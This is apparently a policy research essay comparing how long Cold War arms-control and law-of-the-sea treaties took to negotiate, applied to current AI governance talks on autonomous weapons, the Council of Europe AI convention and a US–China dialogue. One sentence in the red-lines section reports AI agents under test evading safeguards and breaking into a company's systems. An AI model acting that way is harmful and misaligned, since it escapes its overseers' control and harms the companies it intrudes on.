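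Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the idea on a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements without a fixed end date took twice as long to bargain as short-term agreements, including those with a fixed end date. They conclude that negotiators must choose between a treaty that expires, which is quicker to agree, and one without an end date, which takes longer to negotiate but may last longer.

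The difference is large, but an expiry date may not cause all of it. Governments might choose a fixed term because they are in a hurry, or because the subject is routine and they expect to renew the agreement. In that case, adding an end date to a difficult treaty would save less time than the average difference.

The Cold War cases do not fit the pattern well. The Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD have no end date, and neither do the Law of the Sea Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years, took much longer to negotiate than the Outer Space Treaty. In SALT I, the superpowers spent the same 30 months on a treaty of unlimited duration and a five-year agreement.

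Fearon's argument can still explain the fast treaties. The incentive to hold out depends on how much a clause is worth each year as well as on how many years it lasts. The superpowers had no nuclear weapons on the seabed and could not cause earthquakes, so most clauses on these subjects were worth very little to them, even if they lasted forever. The option to withdraw also mattered, because it limits how long a party has to live with a bad clause. A party can leave the Outer Space Treaty, for example, on a year's notice.

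### How unanimity causes delay

Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, use a mathematical model to show how a unanimity rule can cause delay even when every government would gain from agreeing at once and knows what the others want. In the model, governments divide a fixed benefit in a series of rounds:

1. Each government can announce that it will reject any deal that gives it less than a certain share.
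2. Each announcement then either binds the government that made it or fails, by chance. It might fail because new evidence gives the government an excuse to change its mind.
3. One government, chosen at random, proposes a deal. Its own announcement no longer binds it.
4. The others vote. A government whose announcement still binds it must reject an offer below its minimum. If too few accept, another round begins, and the same deal is now worth less to everyone because it comes later.

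The proposer will offer a government no more than it needs to accept, so a government that asks for little can expect to get little. If it announces a large demand and then can't back down, the proposer has to meet that demand to get its agreement. The government is gambling that enough of the others will be able to back down from their own demands, but every government has a reason to take the same gamble. When several of them can't back down, their demands can add up to more than the total benefit of the deal, and nobody can propose terms that everyone will accept.

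More participants make this worse. Suppose that each announcement has an even chance of binding, and that each government demands so much that the proposer can satisfy only one bound government. A deal is then possible only if no more than one of the others is bound:

| Governments | Chance of a deal in each round | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 31% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2% | 51 |

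These figures exaggerate the effect because governments in the model choose their demands and can ask for less in a larger group. But Miettinen and Vanberg also find that delay grows with the number of participants. Under unanimity, the model always has an outcome with delay, and it also has one without delay only if there are few enough governments and their announcements are likely enough to bind. When announcements nearly always bind, an excessive demand almost certainly leads to deadlock, so governments have a reason to make compatible demands.

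The delay disappears under any form of majority rule, even one that requires every government but one to agree. The proposer can then leave one government out, and will leave out the one that demands the most. Governments therefore compete to be included and have no reason to make excessive demands.

Governments can commit themselves to a bargaining position by taking it publicly, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing, or by sending delegates with narrow instructions. Such commitments sometimes fail, as when American and Soviet diplomats wrote an inspection article for the Non-Proliferation Treaty that neither had permission to propose. Voting rules can also affect negotiations. At the landmine conference in Oslo, the United States withdrew its demands rather than lose a vote.

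The model also suggests that unanimity causes more delay when sessions are far apart, because each failed round then adds more time. This was a problem in Geneva, where the disarmament committee's recess after the identical ENMOD drafts lasted almost six months.

Evidence from the European Union broadly supports the point about voting. Häge's *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* reviews earlier studies and reports that EU governments decide faster when they can use a qualified majority. But his simulations suggest that the number of governments still matters under majority rule. In the simulations, governments join others with similar views until their group is large enough to block a decision, and the groups then reach a compromise. The time needed rises almost in proportion to the number of governments, because larger groups take longer to form.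 The simulated talks also finish much sooner when governments are more impatient, and so readier to change position. Whether governments start out divided into two opposing camps makes no difference.

Miettinen and Vanberg leave out a disadvantage of using majority rule for treaties. A state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to join, whereas an EU government that loses a vote usually has to obey the new law. The Law of the Sea conference put off voting until 1982 because a convention without the industrialised countries would have been worth much less. Any country that a treaty needs effectively has a veto, whatever the voting rule.

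### Failed talks and uncertain starting dates

Moser and Rose included only trade agreements that governments had signed, so their data leave out failed negotiations like the one on radiological weapons. This makes their average too low as a guide to how long new talks will take. It may also hide part of the effect of group size. If large groups fail more often, the ones that remain in the data are those that found agreement unusually easy. Hazard models can include unfinished negotiations, so a future study could correct this if someone collected the cases.

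Trade is also an imperfect guide to arms control. Governments sign trade agreements often and can reuse much of the wording. They can compensate a country that loses on one product with better market access for another, and they can usually respond to a broken promise by raising tariffs. A government that destroys its weapons while a rival secretly keeps some may be unable to recover, so it has more reason to insist on inspection rules before it signs. Simonelli's data and the random sample of Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff cover more subjects than trade, but neither study measures how much inspection an agreement required, which was the issue that took up most of the time in the chemical weapons negotiations.

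Starting dates are uncertain even in the best data. Moser and Rose searched news reports for the first announcement of talks and had to leave out some agreements because they could not find one. If two governments began with a joint study, Moser and Rose usually counted the study as the start. Guest notes that the records he used leave out progress made before formal negotiations. ENMOD took one month longer than the average trade agreement in Moser and Rose's data when timed in roughly the same way, from the announcement of talks.

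## Which explanations fit the cases

No single explanation fits every case, but a combination of two comes close. Negotiations were slow when a treaty needed the consent of a government that would have to give up something valuable and let others check that it had done so. Joint drafting by the superpowers also seems to have sped up negotiations, but by less than it appears, because they mostly chose subjects on which neither had much to lose.

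| | Outer space | Seabed weapons | Environmental modification | Biological weapons | Law of the sea | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete draft | June 1966 | March 1969 | September 1974 | July 1969 | None from a government | April 1984 |
| Joint or single text | No joint draft | October 1969 | August 1975 | August 1971 | May 1975 | 1984 |
| Adoption | December 1966 | December 1970 | December 1976 | December 1971 | April 1982 | September 1992 |
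| Entry into force | October 1967 | May 1972 | October 1978 | March 1975 | November 1994 | April 1997 |
| Drafting time | 6 months | 21 months | 26 months | 29 months | 7 years | 8 years 4 months |
| Drafting states | 28 | 2, then up to 31 | 2, then up to 31 | 2, then up to 31 | 160 | 39 |
| Inspections | Visits to stations on celestial bodies | Mostly by agreement | None | None | None for weapons | Routine and on demand |
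| Parties | 118 (2025) | 94 (2018) | 78 | 189 or 190 | 172 | 193 |

The drafting time for the chemical weapons treaty runs from the American draft that negotiators used. Counting from the Soviet-bloc draft of 1972 would make it about twenty years. The figure of 31 is the Geneva committee's membership in 1978, after it had grown, so it is an upper limit for the earlier treaties. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) counts 189 parties to the biological weapons treaty, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190. The party totals for the law of the sea and chemical weapons treaties come from the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

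### Six explanations

One explanation is that treaties are drafted faster when superpowers lead. The four superpower-led treaties each took less than two and a half years, and the other two took about seven years or more. The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence that leadership mattered, because the pace changed when the Soviet position did. Governments argued for 628 days about whether to have a separate treaty, then finished it in 261 days, with the same committee discussing the same weapons throughout. The talks on radiological weapons are the strongest evidence against this explanation, since the superpowers presented an agreed text in 1979 but no treaty resulted.

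Where the superpowers produced a joint draft, they took 7 to 25 months to reach it, and the General Assembly voted 4 to 16 months later. The biological treaty took the longest to reach a joint draft, but the vote then followed sooner than for any of the others. The committee had already been discussing British and Soviet drafts for two years when the joint draft appeared, so other governments had presumably raised most of their objections.

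One explanation is that drafting takes longer when more states take part. The Law of the Sea conference supports this best, as 160 delegations spent six weeks of one session deadlocked before they let three chairmen write a text. SALT II is the strongest evidence against it, because two governments took seven years. The Outer Space Treaty also fits badly, because it took the least time of the four fast treaties even though it was the only one without a joint draft and 28 states had to work through two rival texts together.

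**How wide the agenda was.** The Law of the Sea conference is again the best evidence that a wide agenda slows talks, since a dispute about mining held up rules on navigation. The strongest evidence against this explanation is a later agreement under the same convention. That agreement deals only with marine life beyond national waters, yet governments adopted it in June 2023 after nearly two decades of talks, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026). The whole law of the sea had taken less time, fourteen and a half years from Pardo's speech.

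The Outer Space Treaty also had a fairly wide agenda, including ownership, liability, rescue and weapons. It took less than a third as long as the Seabed Treaty, which had one main prohibition. Delegates negotiating the Outer Space Treaty could leave out whatever they failed to settle, such as a procedure for resolving disputes. A wide agenda probably causes the most delay when a package deal holds up the easy issues until the hardest one is settled.

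Treaties may take longer to draft when they need inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the obvious example. The main counterexample is SALT II, which took seven years to negotiate even though satellites could do most of the checking.

The need for inspections also depends on what a treaty bans. According to FAS, the United States argued in 1969 that a seabed ban limited to weapons of mass destruction would need little inspection, because structures for nuclear weapons would be large and hard to hide, and nobody would break the treaty to install only one or two. The United States thought checking for every kind of weapon would be almost impossible. The negotiators of the fast treaties therefore avoided arguments about inspection partly by banning less.

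Treaties may take longer to draft when governments use or value what the treaty would ban. The large stocks of chemical weapons are the best support for this explanation. Value can matter even without use. Nobody was mining the deep seabed in the 1970s, but the dispute over it was the hardest to settle at the Law of the Sea conference because governments thought the minerals might be worth a great deal.

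The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence against the idea that governments quickly ban only weapons they don't value. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons enough to run a secret programme in breach of the treaty, yet its diplomats finished the text within nine months of dropping their objection to a separate ban. The treaty provided for no inspections, so the Soviet Union could agree to the ban and still expect to keep its weapons.

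This is why value and inspection explain the cases better together than separately. The combination also fits the landmine treaty, which was quick because its organisers did not need the consent of the countries that most wanted mines, and the 1963 test ban, which left both superpowers free to test underground. It cannot explain the failure to agree a treaty on radiological weapons, which hardly anyone wanted and which the draft did not subject to inspection. Because the combination was drawn from these cases, they are not an independent test of it.

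**How much governments had agreed beforehand.** Eight of the nine Outer Space Treaty articles agreed in Geneva came from the 1963 Declaration. Dembling and Arons trace the agreement back further, to the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when countries assumed that satellites could pass over foreign territory. In 1959 the American Bar Association resolved that nobody should appropriate celestial bodies exclusively. The 1963 test ban had already outlawed nuclear explosions in space.

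The law of the sea negotiations are the strongest evidence against this explanation. The General Assembly declared seabed minerals "the common heritage of mankind" in 1970, three years before the conference opened, but governments had not agreed on what the phrase meant. A prior declaration saves time only if the governments that voted for it agree on its meaning.

Six treaties are too few to distinguish between six explanations, especially because the four that were drafted quickly had so much in common. All four dealt with weapons or techniques that at least one superpower did not much want, and none let inspectors enter military sites on Earth without the host's consent. Two comparisons hold more of these conditions constant.

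### Weapons and minerals on the same seabed

Pardo's 1967 proposal covered both the military use of the seabed and its minerals. The General Assembly voted on a weapons treaty three years and four months later. The vote on the Law of the Sea Convention came fourteen years and eight months after the proposal.

In this comparison, the starting date, the proposer and the place are the same, and most of the same governments had an interest in both subjects, but almost everything else about the negotiations differed. A small committee with American and Soviet co-chairs handled the weapons question, while the minerals went to a conference of 160 states with a much wider agenda. The stakes also differed, since many governments wanted a share of the minerals but neither superpower seems to have wanted nuclear weapons on the ocean floor.

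Both negotiations had to decide how much of the sea off a country's coast to treat separately. For weapons, the superpowers settled on 12 miles within seven months of the first draft, although some countries claimed waters out to 200 miles. For the law of the sea, a conference in 1960 had already failed to agree on the width of coastal waters, and 12 miles did not enter a negotiating text until 1975. The same number was easy to agree on when little depended on it. In the weapons treaty, the line decided only where a ban on unwanted weapons began, while in the law of the sea it decided where a state had sovereignty and whether foreign submarines could pass submerged.

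The Seabed Treaty was faster to negotiate partly because it left maritime claims as they were. Its negotiators could pass those disputes, which were the hardest questions, on to the slower Law of the Sea conference.

### Biological and chemical weapons in the same committee

The biological and chemical weapons treaties make a closer comparison, because they shared a negotiating committee, many of the leading governments and a starting point, the Soviet-bloc draft of September 1969. Governments still finished the biological treaty almost 21 years before the chemical one.

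The main differences were military value and inspection. Armies wanted chemical weapons more, and a chemical treaty also affected a large civilian industry. Because these differences were present at the same time, the comparison cannot show how much delay each caused. The period also differed. After 1979 the superpowers no longer chaired the Geneva body, and their relations soon got worse.

Later attempts to add inspections to the biological treaty help separate the two causes, because the weapons and the ban stayed the same. Negotiators worked on a binding agreement in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. In 2022 the parties set up a working group, which also decides by consensus, to cover seven subjects, including verification. By August 2026 the group had spent 50 working days on substance and had ten left before its deadline (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*,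 2026).

On the first morning, delegates objected in the formal meeting to paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. The United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The chair reported the next day that delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the text, but he had set aside some of the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus. Nobody has to honour the agreed paragraphs if the whole report fails.

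More than half a century after the vote, the parties still have no inspection system for biological weapons, which they have all renounced. This suggests that inspection causes delay even when governments say they do not value the weapons concerned. Other factors could also explain the delay. The treaty now has about 190 parties, many more laboratories and companies now have secrets to protect, and some governments may value biological weapons more than they admit.

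### Did the superpowers choose the easy subjects?

The two superpowers could usually choose which treaties to write together. They had good reason to pick subjects on which neither would lose much, and treaties on those subjects would probably have been quick to draft whoever led. If so, the ease of the subject explains both why the superpowers led and why the drafting was fast, and their leadership may have added nothing to the speed.

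An invented example shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose treaties on ten easy subjects always take two years each, and treaties on ten hard subjects always take ten. The superpowers draft the treaties on eight of the easy subjects, and broad negotiations produce the other twelve. The superpowers' treaties take two years on average, while the others take almost nine. Someone comparing the averages would conclude that superpower drafting saves nearly seven years per treaty, although who drafted made no difference.

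The contents of the fast treaties support this argument. The treaties did not restrict military satellites, submarine-tracking devices or small-scale rainmaking, and the biological treaty banned weapons that the United States had already given up. President Nixon said in March 1969 that a seabed agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", which is much easier than stopping one.

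The clearest evidence is how differently the two promises of the 1974 summit turned out. The superpowers produced identical drafts on environmental modification within fourteen months, but never produced them on chemical weapons, which both had. SALT II, which also limited weapons that both sides valued, was slow too.

The best reply is that easy subjects can stall. The radiological weapons treaty should have been at least as easy as the environmental one, whose text it closely followed, but it failed. When little depends on a subject, governments have little reason either to oppose a treaty or to work on one. The environmental convention has suffered from this lack of interest since its adoption. When the UN Secretary-General asked its parties in 2013 whether they wanted a review conference, fewer than the ten needed said yes, according to the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of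 Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026).

On this view, the superpowers put in work that an easy subject would not otherwise have received. They wrote the texts, ran the committee and looked for co-sponsors. They could do less of this for the radiological text because they no longer chaired the committee.

The reply is right that an easy subject was not enough, but it only partly defends superpower leadership, since the failed text also had American and Soviet authors. The biological treaty is better evidence for leadership. Its subject was no easier in April 1971 than in February, but the talks sped up once the Soviet Union changed its position. But this may show only that talks advance when a government able to block them stops blocking them.

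The selection argument probably explains most of the difference in drafting time between the superpower-led treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Leadership probably explains why talks on several easy subjects produced treaties within about two years instead of dragging on for a decade. If so, the fast treaties are poor evidence that two powers could settle a hard subject as quickly.

### What speed cost

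The three treaties with the fewest parties were all drafted fast, but the Biological Weapons Convention was also drafted fairly fast and almost every state has now joined it, so quick drafting does not in itself keep states from joining. The environmental convention's small membership matters more than it would for most disarmament treaties, because its ban on using these techniques protects only parties. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), in *ENMOD*, count only nine new parties in the past twenty years and note that few African and Middle Eastern states have joined.

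France and China stayed outside several of the superpowers' texts. France abstained in the votes on the seabed and biological treaties, and it is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has not joined the environmental convention. The government in Beijing took over China's UN seat only in October 1971, after the votes on the space and seabed treaties. It joined the Outer Space Treaty at the end of 1983 and the biological convention on 15 November 1984, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. For more than a decade, neither of these treaties bound China, which had nuclear weapons and a space programme.

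The superpowers may have thought this acceptable, since neither France nor China could match them. But the broad negotiation of the Law of the Sea Convention did not bring in every major power quickly either. France and China joined in 1996, fourteen years after the vote, and the United States has never joined.

Enforcement suffered more. A complaint under the seabed, environmental or biological treaty can end up in the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action. Unlike the chemical convention, the biological convention does not require its parties to set up a national authority to oversee compliance. Its finances also suggest that it has little machinery. UNODA estimates that, if they joined, Israel would contribute $11,922 and Chad $64.

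The parts missing from a weak treaty have been hard to add later, although negotiators often defend such a treaty as a first step. Parties to the environmental convention tried to clarify or remove its threshold at review conferences but, UNODA reports, could not reach consensus. Parties to the biological convention have had the same trouble adding verification.

Postponing questions worked better for outer space, at least at first. Governments agreed on the promised treaties on rescue and liability by 1972, but a 1979 agreement on the moon and its resources has only 18 parties. In 1959 a UN committee had decided that exploiting celestial bodies was too remote a prospect to be a priority, and the Outer Space Treaty barely covers it. In 2015 the United States passed a law allowing its companies to mine in space, and lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty's ban on national appropriation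 permits this. Postponement works well for questions that governments will find easy to settle later, but badly when what is at stake is likely to become more valuable.

All four fast treaties nevertheless remain in force. Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 found the Seabed Treaty effective, although no country seems to have wanted to break it. A quickly drafted treaty may not last as long if its members later want the weapon it covers, as the recent withdrawals from the landmine ban suggest.

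An early treaty can also become more useful over time. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken argue that the techniques banned by the environmental convention are less hypothetical than they were, partly because researchers are developing ways to alter the climate. They work for the Red Cross, which offers to help states join the convention, and they do not show that any government is planning such an attack. But if an attack became possible, the United States, Russia and China would already have promised not to carry one out against other parties. That promise would probably be much harder to negotiate after one of them had the weapon.

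Defenders of the biological convention can make a similar case. CBW Events concedes that the convention lacks verification and an institutional structure, but gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That seems plausible, though the convention's effect is hard to separate from that of the low opinion many armed forces had of these weapons.

### What the slow treaties gained

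The chemical convention gained the most from its extra years. It has 193 parties, more than any other treaty in the table, and its inspectors can enter military and civilian sites. Leaving inspectors out of a quick treaty does more harm if a party wants to cheat. The Seabed Treaty probably lost nothing by it, but a chemical ban without inspectors might have disarmed only the governments that obeyed it.

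The gains from the Law of the Sea Convention are more mixed. It became the framework for later agreements, including a marine life agreement that entered into force in January 2026 with 83 parties. The United States has not joined the convention, but US law largely follows it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026). A treaty on navigation alone might have offered landlocked and developing countries too little to attract so many members.

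However, the long negotiation did not by itself win over most industrialised states. The United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* shows 63 parties on 28 July 1994, when the General Assembly adopted the agreement changing the mining rules. By the end of 1997 there were 122, and the states that had joined since included Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and Britain.

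## How long AI negotiations have taken so far

Governments have finished one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted it in 2024 after about two years of work. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in November 2026 the governments taking part still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. The United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, but neither has said it is drafting a treaty.

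| | Autonomous weapons | Council of Europe convention | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period counted | 2014 to November 2026 | 2022 to May 2024 | May to November 2026 |
| Time | About 12 years | About 2 years | 6 months |
| Participants | 128 parties | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states | 2 |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Adoption by the 46 members' ministers | Both must agree |
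| Result | Two more years to develop an instrument, which may not be binding | Binding convention | A dialogue and a planned incident channel |

These periods cover whole negotiations. Drafting time would be shorter for the Council of Europe, because its committee presumably did not start with a complete text. The United States and China have not begun drafting.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets, without a human choosing each one. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The landmine rules that disappointed Canada in May 1996 were a protocol to this convention. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's coverage, says the CCW has produced no new law regulating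 weapons in the past 30 years. This is true of limits on weapons themselves, but the CCW did add a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

The parties have given their experts a little more authority every few years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Three informal meetings of experts |
| 2016 | Review conference creates a formal expert group |
| December 2021 | Review conference agrees only to continue talks |
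| November 2023 | Parties ask the group to write elements of an instrument |
| 4 September 2026 | Group adopts its final report |
| 21 November 2026 | Review conference gives the group two years to develop an instrument |

The early meetings on lethal autonomous weapons discussed questions about the technology and did not draft rules, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted a new treaty was necessary, according to newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), which relays a Reuters report. Felix Baumann, the Swiss disarmament ambassador, warned that year that the technology might outpace the discussions.

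The 2023 mandate was the first to last three years. It required the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but left open what kind of instrument (UNODA, 2025). The group had to report to the review conference at the end of 2026. Governments also asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if it could, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing published by the Netherlands' mission to the Conference on Disarmament. The group did not adopt its report until 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (transcript in United Nations, 2026).

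Consensus affected the content of the draft as well as the pace of the talks. RBC-Ukraine reports that at one Geneva meeting, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. Campaigners also asked for a one-year mandate in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). More than 100 states wanted new law, and 163 had supported a call for negotiations in October, when it came before a UN General Assembly committee.

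The mandate agreed early on 21 November was weaker. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's president said some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

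Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed binding rules, as did Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Without the Russian objections, the conference might have started treaty negotiations, but several countries developing these weapons would still have had reasons not to join the treaty.

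Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The group can now write an instrument instead of a list of elements, which supports her view, but any party can still block it in 2028, fourteen years after the first meeting. Governments missed the 2026 deadline set by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, whether it was for concluding a treaty, as Anews reports, or for starting negotiations, as described in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report.

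Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that states can agree treaties in 15 months. The landmine ban took less time, but its organisers had left the CCW, which requires consensus. In 2021 a campaigner expected New Zealand or Austria to start similar talks on autonomous weapons outside the UN. Five years later both were still asking the CCW to negotiate. Leaving the CCW would probably produce a text sooner but exclude some of the governments most likely to use the weapons.

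### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are used. Negotiations began in 2022. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* lists the participants as the 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States. The member states' ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

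The negotiators made agreement easier by limiting what the convention covers. Under Article 3, governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government must either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through other measures that fit the convention's purpose. The convention places this duty on governments, although sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* describes it as a duty on businesses to manage their own risks.

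Article 3 also excludes national defence. Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. The convention therefore avoids the military questions that have held up the CCW talks.

Governments with very different laws on companies could accept these terms. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the freedom to adapt the measures to each country's legal system, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The disadvantage is that two parties can regulate the same company very differently and both comply. This matters a lot for advanced AI because private companies develop most of it.

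Ratification has been slower. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel are among the signatories. The European Parliament approved EU membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU's governments still had to give final approval. North Macedonia still had to study how the convention would fit its law. More than two years after the convention opened for signature, it is unclear whether five ratifications have been completed, and therefore whether it is in force.

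China did not take part in the negotiations. The talks show that dozens of governments can agree on binding principles for AI within about two years, but they offer little evidence of how long it would take to agree on limits binding on both the United States and China.

### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI under President Biden. Chris McGuire, who led American AI policy at the National Security Council, says in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) that American experts wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese side focused on export controls. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". He gave no mechanism or timetable.

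The next talks on AI were part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, had just met in New York for about eight hours and discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents.

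Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
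| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese statement does not use the term. The difference has little practical effect on a dialogue, but a treaty would need a definition both governments accept.

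Trump also played down the agreement. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the promised "next exchange" as this meeting. If that is right, the exchange took place on time. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session on testing.

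Accounts of the outcome differ. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is an American account of a conversation, not a published joint text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) claims a broader agreement on safety but gives no terms. The same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the CCW that week, the American delegation mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but still refused to support a binding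 treaty.

There is no public sign that the two governments are drafting an AI treaty. They have committed only to exchange views and set up the channel. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but the memorandum concerns their armed forces in general.

Even the channel needs more work. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could be one trigger for an alert.

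The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It notes that both sides then understood what a nuclear incident was, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. Agreeing on that definition would be useful practice for a treaty, and much easier than agreeing on limits. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

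### The "red lines" deadline

In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, scientists and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії" для використання штучного інтелекту* reports that their examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that people cannot shut down. The campaign wanted independent verification and an international body to oversee the bans, but left governments to decide exactly what to prohibit.

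Governments do not appear to have agreed on any such bans, and with so little of 2026 left they will almost certainly miss the deadline. They have produced two weaker statements:

- On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing of advanced models and asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.
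- On 9 November a group of governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported independent assessments and better incident reporting at a meeting organised by France. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The campaign may have encouraged these statements, but recent cases of AI systems evading safeguards probably had more influence. The leaders who signed the September call cited such cases, including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

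Lloyd Axworthy's deadline for a landmine treaty was about as short as the red lines campaign's, and governments met it. But unlike the landmine organisers, the campaign had no draft and no power to convene a negotiation. Many of its proposed bans would also achieve little without the United States and China, so a coalition of willing countries could not simply go ahead without them.

### Which Cold War negotiations these resemble

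The American-Chinese talks most resemble the Cold War negotiations that produced joint drafts, because two leading powers are talking privately before involving anyone else. The closest comparison is with the negotiations on environmental warfare as they stood in July 1974, when Nixon and Brezhnev had promised talks but had no joint text. The two countries' identical drafts followed 414 days later. The same interval from 25 September 2026 would end in November 2027.

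There are good reasons to expect a slower pace, or no draft at all. Both governments already have AI and value it highly, which makes it more like chemical weapons, on which the same summit led to no joint draft. Trump's wish to protect the American lead makes any agreement that limits development even harder to reach.

The CCW most resembles the slow conferences, especially the Geneva working group on chemical weapons between 1980 and 1984, which also lacked authority to negotiate a treaty. Unlike the Law of the Sea conference, it deals with one kind of weapon and has no package deal. It is slow mainly because its consensus rule gives a veto to governments that want to keep their options open.

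The Council of Europe's convention fits neither group well. Its 58 participants wrote the text together in about the time the superpowers and the Geneva committee needed for the Seabed Treaty. Like that treaty's negotiators, they avoided asking governments to give up the military activities those governments valued most.

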